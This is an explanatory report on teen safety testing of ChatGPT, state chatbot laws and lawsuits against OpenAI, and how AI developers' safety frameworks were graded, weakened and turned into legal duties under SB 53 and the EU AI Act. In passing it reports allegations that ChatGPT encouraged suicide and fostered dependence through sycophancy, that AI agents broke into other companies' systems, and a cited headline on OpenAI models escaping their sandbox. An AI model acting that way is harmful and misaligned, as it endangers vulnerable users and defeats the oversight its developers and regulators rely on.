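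The number of answers with any resource changed by about six out of 201, which could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals for depression is far too large to be chance, but the teen settings may not have caused it. The testers acknowledge that OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. ChatGPT refused sexual role-play in both rounds, and clinicians thought that much of what it said in a crisis after the launch was sound, and sometimes better than before. But it asked far fewer follow-up questions, so it was less likely to find out whether a teenager was in immediate danger.

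Common Sense Media tried to trigger parental alerts with more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent. After up to an hour of explicit messages about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, no parent had received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and it updated its help page to say so. Some of the test accounts had been linked for longer, but the testers do not say how many, which makes the result less damning. The test still revealed a delay that parents needed to know about. In the longer tests, two alerts before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first crisis message, and two after the launch arrived within an hour, but four alerts are too few to show that the system became faster.

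Age prediction did worse. Testers opened accounts as 19-year-olds and spent seven days sending about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as middle-school homework and puberty. ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version, even after they said they were 13 and it acknowledged this in its replies. If a child has lied about their age, every other protection for teenagers depends on age prediction. In July, OpenAI had promised more frequent break reminders, but the testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in very long chats, so a teenager who keeps opening new chats may never see one.

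OpenAI disputes the findings. In Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, the company said that much of the testing may have taken place before parental controls were fully active. That could explain the missing alerts, but not the drop in hotline referrals or the failure of age prediction. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, partly funds the institute that ran the tests. The institute showed OpenAI a draft but gave it no say over the conclusions, and published its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk". That rating is harsher than the mixed results might suggest because it puts the most weight on severe harms.

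Much remains unmeasured. At the launch, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how many families link their accounts, how often alerts fail and how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age. Tests with invented users can partly answer the last two questions, but only OpenAI has the records to answer the first. OpenAI also says that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. Outsiders cannot check that figure, and an average would not show a small group of very heavy users, who are probably most at risk. Nobody outside the companies seems to have measured how many minors still reach Character.AI's open-ended chats by claiming to be adults, or whether any of these changes has reduced self-harm.

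### California's chatbot laws

California passed its first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in October 2025, and it took effect the following January. Operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is an AI. People harmed by a violation can sue.

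Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable of" encouraging self-harm, having sexual conversations or doing several other things. Newsom feared that the bill would in practice ban minors from using chatbots. His concern was reasonable, because no developer can show that a language model is incapable of giving a bad answer.

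On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed Adam's Law, a compromise named after Adam Raine. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the law requires age verification, parental controls, timely crisis support and a way to report incidents. A company is also liable if it fails to take "reasonable measures" against outputs such as encouragement of self-harm, romantic role-play, excessive flattery and manipulation that cuts users off from friends and family. This standard depends on how hard the developer tried to prevent such outputs, whereas the vetoed bill's standard depended on what a chatbot could do. Developers can actually meet the new standard, but courts will have to decide how much effort is enough.

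OpenAI helped negotiate the law and then endorsed it. A year earlier, it had argued that state AI laws would create confusion and heavy compliance costs, and had backed the goal of a single national approach. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also joined the talks, and OpenAI says they were equally involved. Anthropic secured an exemption because it does not allow users under 18. Forlini's source described some of the negotiations as intense but would not say what the disputes were about, so outsiders cannot tell which protections the companies weakened or removed.

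OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens 23 days before Newsom signed the law, and already had versions of several features the law requires. A cynical reading is that OpenAI helped write a law it could already comply with, but it may also have built those features because it expected the law. Supporting the law made commercial sense either way, because rivals that serve teenagers must also curb excessive flattery.

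### The states sue OpenAI

Adam's Law applies in only one state, but attorneys general elsewhere have sued without waiting for similar laws in their own states. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind by a state. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Six of the eight had signed the letter of August 2025. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which also reports that 42 attorneys general took part in similar litigation against Meta in 2023.

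Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states coordinated their cases and share the same lawyers. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, violence and delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and collected children's data without proper consent. They describe its sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways of making users dependent. The complaints also cover AI agents that broke into other companies' systems, over which California has filed a separate lawsuit.

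The states mainly argue that OpenAI misled consumers by claiming that ChatGPT was safe. Every state already has a law against deceiving consumers, so this argument doesn't require a new AI law. The states can also use the company's own safety measures and promises against it. In their complaints, they call several of these a façade, including the app's age rating and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research.

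This theory directly discourages performative compliance, because it makes an empty safety claim a liability instead of an easy defence. But a company can also avoid the liability by making fewer claims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that telling parents a chatbot is safe for teenagers brings in $80m a year, making the claim true costs $50m, and a false claim carries expected penalties of $200m. The company then does best by making the claim true, which leaves it $30m ahead. If the claim brings in only $30m, making it true loses $20m, so the company drops the claim and teenagers get the same chatbot. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that the states also allege OpenAI created a public nuisance. This partly guards against that outcome, because the allegation concerns danger to the public as well as what the company said. Adam's Law guards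 against it more fully, because its duties apply whatever a developer advertises.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect and that it would keep adding safeguards. It also said it wanted policies for the whole industry and "not just one company". Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that all of the states' allegations might date from before ChatGPT for Teens. This may be OpenAI's strongest answer, although the states doubt that the new version is any less dangerous.

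In its lawsuit of 17 November, Oregon says that the new version has safeguards that are easy to bypass and did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide or eating disorders, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). The state wants stronger safeguards and at least $2.035bn. A product that OpenAI launched in response to concerns about teenagers has therefore become evidence in a case against it. Developers will have less reason to build safeguards if courts treat a flawed one as no better than none, but if courts are too quick to reject that argument, a developer could protect itself with a token feature for teenagers.

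No court has yet decided the states' claims. Many such cases end in a settlement. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18bn and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state. The states suing OpenAI also want changes to its conduct. Some of their demands would be easy to verify, such as an end to misleading safety claims. Arkansas makes a much broader demand for limits on developing self-improving models until further safeguards are in place, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. A settlement would do more for teenagers than either of these demands if it required working parental alerts and let an outside tester check them every few months.

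## Safety frameworks copied by rivals, graded by outsiders and then weakened

Outsiders have mostly had to rely on developers' promises about dangers that have not yet arrived, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The most detailed promises are in safety frameworks, published policies that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a developer will apply when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and most of its large American rivals had their own by early 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the best-known promise in its framework, which was to stop if its safeguards were not ready.

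### How the practice spread

Governments were asking for promises before any safety framework existed. In July 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, explains that the companies agreed to share safety practices and what they learned about how malicious users get around safeguards, and to publish more about what their models can and cannot do. Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing such practices. The White House's endorsement may also have helped the companies by calming fears that this kind of cooperation would break antitrust law.

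Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy followed two months later. It consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a stated level of ability, such as enough skill in biology to help someone make a weapon, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

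Anthropic (2026) has since said it hoped the policy would make its staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It also hoped rivals would introduce similar policies in a "race to the top", and that those policies might later become industry standards or laws.

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI's first version came out in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's came out in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's and days before governments and AI companies met at a summit in Seoul. Google may have been copying Anthropic, preparing for the summit, or both. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) credits METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, with a crucial role in popularising such frameworks.

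Government summits explain what happened next better than imitation of Anthropic does. In Seoul, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which required them to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By September 2024 only four companies had published one, and another 13 had promised to. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had gone 17 months without following Anthropic's example when they published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the deadline.

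The commitments carried no penalty, and some signatories ignored them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed. A summit deadline seems to have worked best on large companies that governments could easily embarrass.

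The frameworks that did appear had a lot in common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine of them set capability thresholds and 11 covered protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. But NVIDIA and Cohere focused more on risks in particular fields of use than on catastrophes, and xAI and Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores.

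### Grading the White House promises

Outsiders began grading companies almost as soon as the promises appeared. In late 2023, before the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England, 15 researchers scored companies' published policies against 42 practices listed by the British government. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence reported that no company met more than 82% of them. The researchers hoped the comparison would encourage companies to compete to do better.

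In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues later scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about their conduct under the eight White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. On securing model weights, the average was only 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on that measure, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

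A zero here means only that the researchers found no public evidence that the company guards its files. Security is also the area where developers have the best excuse for silence, because a detailed description could help a thief. But the companies had promised the White House that they would invest in security, and outsiders can't tell whether they did without seeing either the security itself or a credible description of it. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reports that several people still considered the commitments a good first step, because companies could act on them faster than a legislature could pass a law.

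### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how companies manage AI risk. They graded the frameworks themselves and disregarded everything else the 12 companies had published. They drew their 65 criteria from practices in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, and divided them into four equally weighted groups:

- identifying risks;
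- analysing them and setting limits;
- treating them with safeguards;
- governing the whole process.

For each criterion, a framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A firm commitment ("we will") scored higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups and another did it for the fourth. Two others checked that the scoring was consistent across companies. SaferAI published the reasoning behind all 780 scores.

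Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. These scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational standard that older industries took decades to reach. They therefore calculated a fairer benchmark from the best score any company achieved on each criterion. Anthropic, for instance, scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, and G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for its risk committee. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 51%. Each of those practices is already in some developer's framework, so a company would find it hard to argue that any of them is impossible.

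The companies scored worst on independence. All 12 scored zero on whether they promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, a criterion similar to the last of the five tests of real effort. Anthropic commissioned an outside review about once a year, but it checked only whether the company had followed its procedures. The chemical industry's Responsible Care codes had the same limitation.

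A grade based only on a developer's safety framework doesn't measure what the developer does. xAI scored 31% for analysing how its models might cause harm, the second-best result of the 12, and a developer with good practices but a vague document would have scored lower. Yet xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Grok 4's results on tests of cyber ability also exceeded the thresholds in an early draft of the framework. The final version, published in August, left out the draft's specific capability thresholds.

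The choice of evidence also changes the ranking. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which considers a much wider range of conduct, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which it ranked third. It discloses this and publishes its reasoning, so readers can check whether it was generous. Its assessment covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not the February 2026 rewrite.

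### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, sent nine companies a survey and collected evidence on them under 37 indicators, from benchmark results to the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in six areas. The institute converted the letters to numbers, averaged them across experts for each area, and then averaged the six areas to get an overall score.

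| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score in summer (maximum 4.3) | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

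Letter grades make some differences look larger than they are. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02, and its drop from C+ to C may reflect a very small change. Anthropic missed a B−, which starts at 2.7, by 0.04. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is much larger and less likely to depend on one expert's marks.

Readers can't see how far the experts disagreed, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. It also let each expert decide how much weight to give each indicator, and not every expert graded every area. Most of the evidence comes from public documents, which the institute had to assume were truthful. It did not try to grade security for model weights, because companies disclose so little about how they protect them. It used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the part on safety frameworks. Its experts gave their own grades, but the two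 assessments are less independent than they look, and a mistake in SaferAI's evidence could affect both.

A campaigning publisher also has some influence over what counts as safe. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. A company could run excellent tests and still reasonably refuse to sign. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the graders share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights openly, because their customers add the safety controls they need. This objection has some merit for ordinary business uses, but a malicious customer will not add any controls. It also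 does not explain why, when the index came out, Mistral had still not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

### Do grades change conduct?

Meta is the best evidence for this. It rose from sixth place to fourth between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, and the Future of Life Institute credits it with a framework that describes risks and possible threats in more detail. Meta also pays outsiders who report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. The two companies it overtook, Z.ai and xAI, both got worse grades than before, but Meta's new score would have put it ahead of any company that still had a D.

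It is much less clear that Meta did this because of the index. The institute says that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as deadlines approached under new American and European laws, some of which require these documents. Meta could have written the same framework to satisfy those laws and improved its grade as a result. The index also lists Meta among four companies that weakened or dropped a promise to pause. The experts also had a low opinion of how Meta treats staff who raise concerns, because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement despite having a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper.

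Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions and noted that more than half of them had answered it. Participation has risen since the first edition, when he says there was little or no interest, but it has not grown recently. Five of nine companies answered in 2026, and five of eight had answered for the winter edition, according to Fortune (2025). xAI stopped answering, and its grade fell to an F.

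A company seems to lose very little by not answering the survey. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and a company that doesn't answer also gives up the chance to describe work that outsiders can't see. But Alibaba Cloud did not answer and scored 0.87, while Z.ai did and scored 0.88. Nothing suggests that the four companies that didn't answer lost customers as a result. A bad grade can matter to a developer that recruits safety researchers or sells to cautious businesses, but those developers were already at the top of the table. No regulator acts on a D−, whereas a regulator backed the honest audits in Gujarat.

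Criticism of one specific lapse may work better than an overall grade, because the company has to explain itself. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, in March 2025 but published its model card only some weeks later. Critics said the delay broke promises Google had made to the White House and in Seoul. In August, 60 British parliamentarians made the same accusation in an open letter. Google had described the March release as experimental and said it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It told the letter's supporters that it was honouring its public commitments and that the model had undergone rigorous checks, some by outside testers.

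Members of the public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro from March, and they could misuse it just as easily whether Google called it experimental or released. Google's distinction would have mattered if only a few testers had been able to use the model. The criticism may have led Google to publish the model card sooner, although the company had already said it would publish one. The dispute also showed a gap in voluntary promises, because Google could decide for itself when a model counted as released.

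### What Anthropic removed and what it added

Anthropic had been adjusting its framework before the rewrite of February 2026. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones. In May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that few employees would be capable of such a theft and that the main danger came from other routes. Both changes had plausible reasons, but the second made the ASL-3 standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first put it into force.

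Version 3.0 went much further. Duffy and Eadicicco report in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that Anthropic removed the requirement to pause training of more powerful models if their abilities exceeded its capacity to control them. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard on its own. It announced the new policy on the day of the Pentagon's ultimatum, but Duffy and Eadicicco found no clear link between the two.

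Anthropic also now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it calls nonbinding, and grades its own progress against them. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report, which explains how dangerous its models are, how well its safeguards work and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If Anthropic relies on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company from outside the board, must approve the report.

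The external reviews could be the most valuable addition. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, reviewers see a nearly complete Risk Report and publish their assessment of it. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They must keep confidential information private, but are otherwise free to criticise the report and the company's conduct. None of the 12 frameworks that SaferAI graded, including Anthropic's earlier policy, offered anything comparable.

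But unless the Trust asks for one, a review is compulsory only when two conditions are met. The model must be "highly capable", which roughly means that it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. The public version of the report must also leave out so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable. In July it clarified that a model would not meet the test of pace if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but other obstacles kept overall progress constant. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, but the clarification means that the review, and the promises to delay that depend on the same threshold, may apply later than some readers would have expected.

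### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic said parts of the old policy had worked. To meet the ASL-3 standard, its engineers built better classifiers, programs that block requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Some other companies adopted similar ones. This is the company's own account, but the classifiers are real safeguards that outsiders can attack and test. Anthropic has promised not to weaken them.

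Anthropic gave three reasons for changing the rest. The first was that nobody could say with confidence when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

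Anthropic had also expected governments to act as the evidence of danger grew, but the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, the company doubted it could meet the higher safety levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

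The last reason is most convincing as an argument against promising a particular level of security, because a developer shouldn't promise something it can't do. It is less convincing against a promise to pause, which is meant to make a company stop when adequate safeguards are unavailable, even if they are impossible to build. Anthropic decided it was not willing to stop alone.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

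Other developers had been moving in the same direction. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks compared the risk from their own models with that from competitors' models. A company that does this might weaken its safeguards if a rival released an equally capable model with weaker ones.

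The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no clause allowing them to relax safeguards in response to other developers' conduct, and Anthropic's had only a narrow one. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the clause to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, but it must announce the change, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its protocols might depend on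 whether others adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September but kept a narrower provision about security.

Meta's framework defines a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. Microsoft and Amazon use looser wording about the extra help a model provides beyond existing tools.

These clauses assume that if criminals can already get dangerous help from one model, strict safeguards on a second model inconvenience its honest users and barely slow the criminals down. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitive but doubt that a developer could apply it reliably. The developer would have to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would add little risk. Anthropic had difficulty establishing how capable even its own model was.

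The argument also fails for some kinds of harm. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a million, doubling the number of people using such chatbots doubles the number who are hurt, whatever rivals are doing. Two models with different strengths could also be more dangerous together than either alone.

Even accurate comparisons can lower standards step by step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model may carry up to 10% more risk than the riskiest one already on the market. After *n* such releases the risk is

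*R*ₙ = *R*₀ × 1.1ⁿ,

so after eight it has more than doubled, although no developer ever accepted an increase of more than a tenth. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would prevent this spiral if every developer made it and kept it. It would still let the whole industry sink almost to the level of its least careful member.

Anthropic's new policy also contains promises that become stricter when rivals behave well. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, and will delay until it has done so. If a single competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar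 cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay development or deployment.

None of these promises covers a close race in which some competitors have weak safeguards. Anthropic says in the same document that such a race looks likely enough to prepare for, but it offers only to "strongly consider" a pause if one happens.

### Would pausing alone make the world safer?

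Sceptics had long predicted that developers would abandon these promises once they became inconvenient. They argued that a company's leaders could rewrite a framework the company had written itself. Investors who had paid for enormous amounts of computing power would not let a finished model sit unused, and the public was unlikely to punish a company for breaking a policy few people had read. Meta had gone without a framework for more than a year with no obvious harm to its business.

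The sceptics have mostly been right about pausing. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic dropped its pledge before it had ever forced the company to stop. The sceptics also expected frameworks to achieve very little, but Anthropic says its framework did make it build the ASL-3 safeguards. The company kept the part of the framework that it could carry out at what it called "reasonable costs".

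Anthropic disputes that it put convenience first. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were racing ahead. The company argues that if a careful developer pauses, the least careful ones set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do research on the most advanced models or influence policy.

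Whether this is right depends on a comparison. Let *a* be the risk that the careful developer's own models add to the world, and *d* the extra risk that arises elsewhere because it has stopped. Pausing alone makes the world safer if

*a* > *d*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the careful developer's models add 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and a rival's add 5, for a total of 7. If the careful developer pauses and its customers move to the rival, the rival's contribution might rise to 6, and the total risk still falls. If the rival also speeds up, and nobody replaces the careful developer's safety research, the rival's contribution might rise to 8, so the pause would increase the total risk.

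Nobody has measured *d*, and it probably varies with the danger. A pause does little to stop criminals who can use another company's model. It does much more to prevent a developer from losing control of its own system, because the system isn't built during the pause. The likely length of the pause matters too. A developer that stops for two months to fix a known flaw will fall much less far behind its rivals than one that stops indefinitely.

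Anthropic is also a poor judge of its own case, because pausing would lose it a great deal of money, which gives it a strong reason to overestimate *d*. Competition was already fierce when it made the original pledge in 2023, so competition alone can't explain the change. By its own account, Anthropic no longer expected governments to eventually impose binding rules on every developer. Some of its conduct fits this explanation, since it kept the ASL-3 safeguards after dropping the pledge and gave $20m to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

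Developers have since begun to speak in favour of pausing together. The 2026 index notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All of them made this conditional on several leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time under terms that each could verify. No company offered to go first, and none defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended. Such a promise doesn't require a developer to do anything until the others agree to stop. Anthropic's policy says that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and judge whether each has made an adequate case for safety.

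## How California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act turn published promises into legal duties

A developer can abandon a voluntary safety framework whenever it wants. California and the European Union have tried to change that. In both places, the developer writes its own framework, the law requires the developer to follow it, and a regulator can punish broken or false promises. Officials therefore don't have to decide which tests are best or how strong each safeguard should be. The obvious weakness is that a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

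### From a vetoed bill to SB 53

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was stricter than SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. Before training their largest models, developers would have had to write safety protocols and build in a way to shut the models down, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and required yearly independent audits from 2026, according to a digest on LegiPlex. A developer could therefore have kept every promise in its framework and still broken the law by releasing a model that posed such a risk.

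OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill, and eight Californian members of Congress called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", Mission Local reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*).

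Newsom then commissioned a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The state would trust developers to design their own precautions, since they have most of the technical knowledge, and public bodies would check their claims. In July 2025 Wiener rewrote SB 53, a smaller bill, to follow this advice.

Legislators narrowed SB 53 before passing it. According to a later analysis by the California State Assembly, they cut the maximum penalty from $10m to $1m, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on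 1 January 2026.

### What SB 53 requires

*SB 53*, GovBuddy's copy of the enacted law, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500m in the previous year. Most of the duties fall on large developers.

Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1bn of property. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The framework has to address ten subjects, including capability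 thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and the dangers of using a model inside the company. The developer decides what to promise on each. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It can do this in its system card. It also sends the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

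Developers of any size have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger. The definition is so narrow that even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. From January 2027 the office will publish yearly summaries that do not name the developers.

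SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. A developer can't punish them for warning the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for warnings and report back every month on what the company has done. If an employee shows in court that a warning contributed to a punishment, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the warning.

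Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that reduced the number of people who qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections. The new provisions don't cover an engineer outside the safety team. However, older California law already protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation, and it is now illegal for a developer to break its safety framework. The engineer is therefore most exposed when reporting a danger that doesn't involve a broken law or promise.

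Only the attorney general can enforce the main duties. The penalty is up to $1m for each missing document, unreported incident, false statement or failure to follow the framework.

### The European rules and their code

The EU's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since 2 August 2025, developers putting new models of this kind on the European market have had to test them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027.

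The act states these duties briefly, and a code of practice drafted by independent experts for the European Commission fills in the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the act. Signatories write a framework, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and send a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. They must consider at least four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

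Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but rejected those on transparency and copyright. Signing seems to be a poor guide to effort, since Meta did better than xAI in the AI Safety Index a year later.

| | SB 53 | EU act and code |
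|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue threshold | $500m for most duties | None |
| Who sees the framework | The public, with redactions | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Outside testing | Developer describes its approach | Code expects it, with exceptions |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
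| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

For a big company, the EU's maximum penalty is far larger than California's. Suppose a developer with $20bn in revenue is considering skipping a $10m safeguard it has promised, and has a 20% chance of getting caught. In California, one violation carries an expected penalty of at most $200,000. The safeguard would pay for itself only if California, having caught the developer, proved 50 violations and won the maximum for each. In the EU, the maximum fine would be $600m, which makes the expected penalty up to $120m. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and courts may overturn even a much smaller fine, as Italy's case against OpenAI shows.

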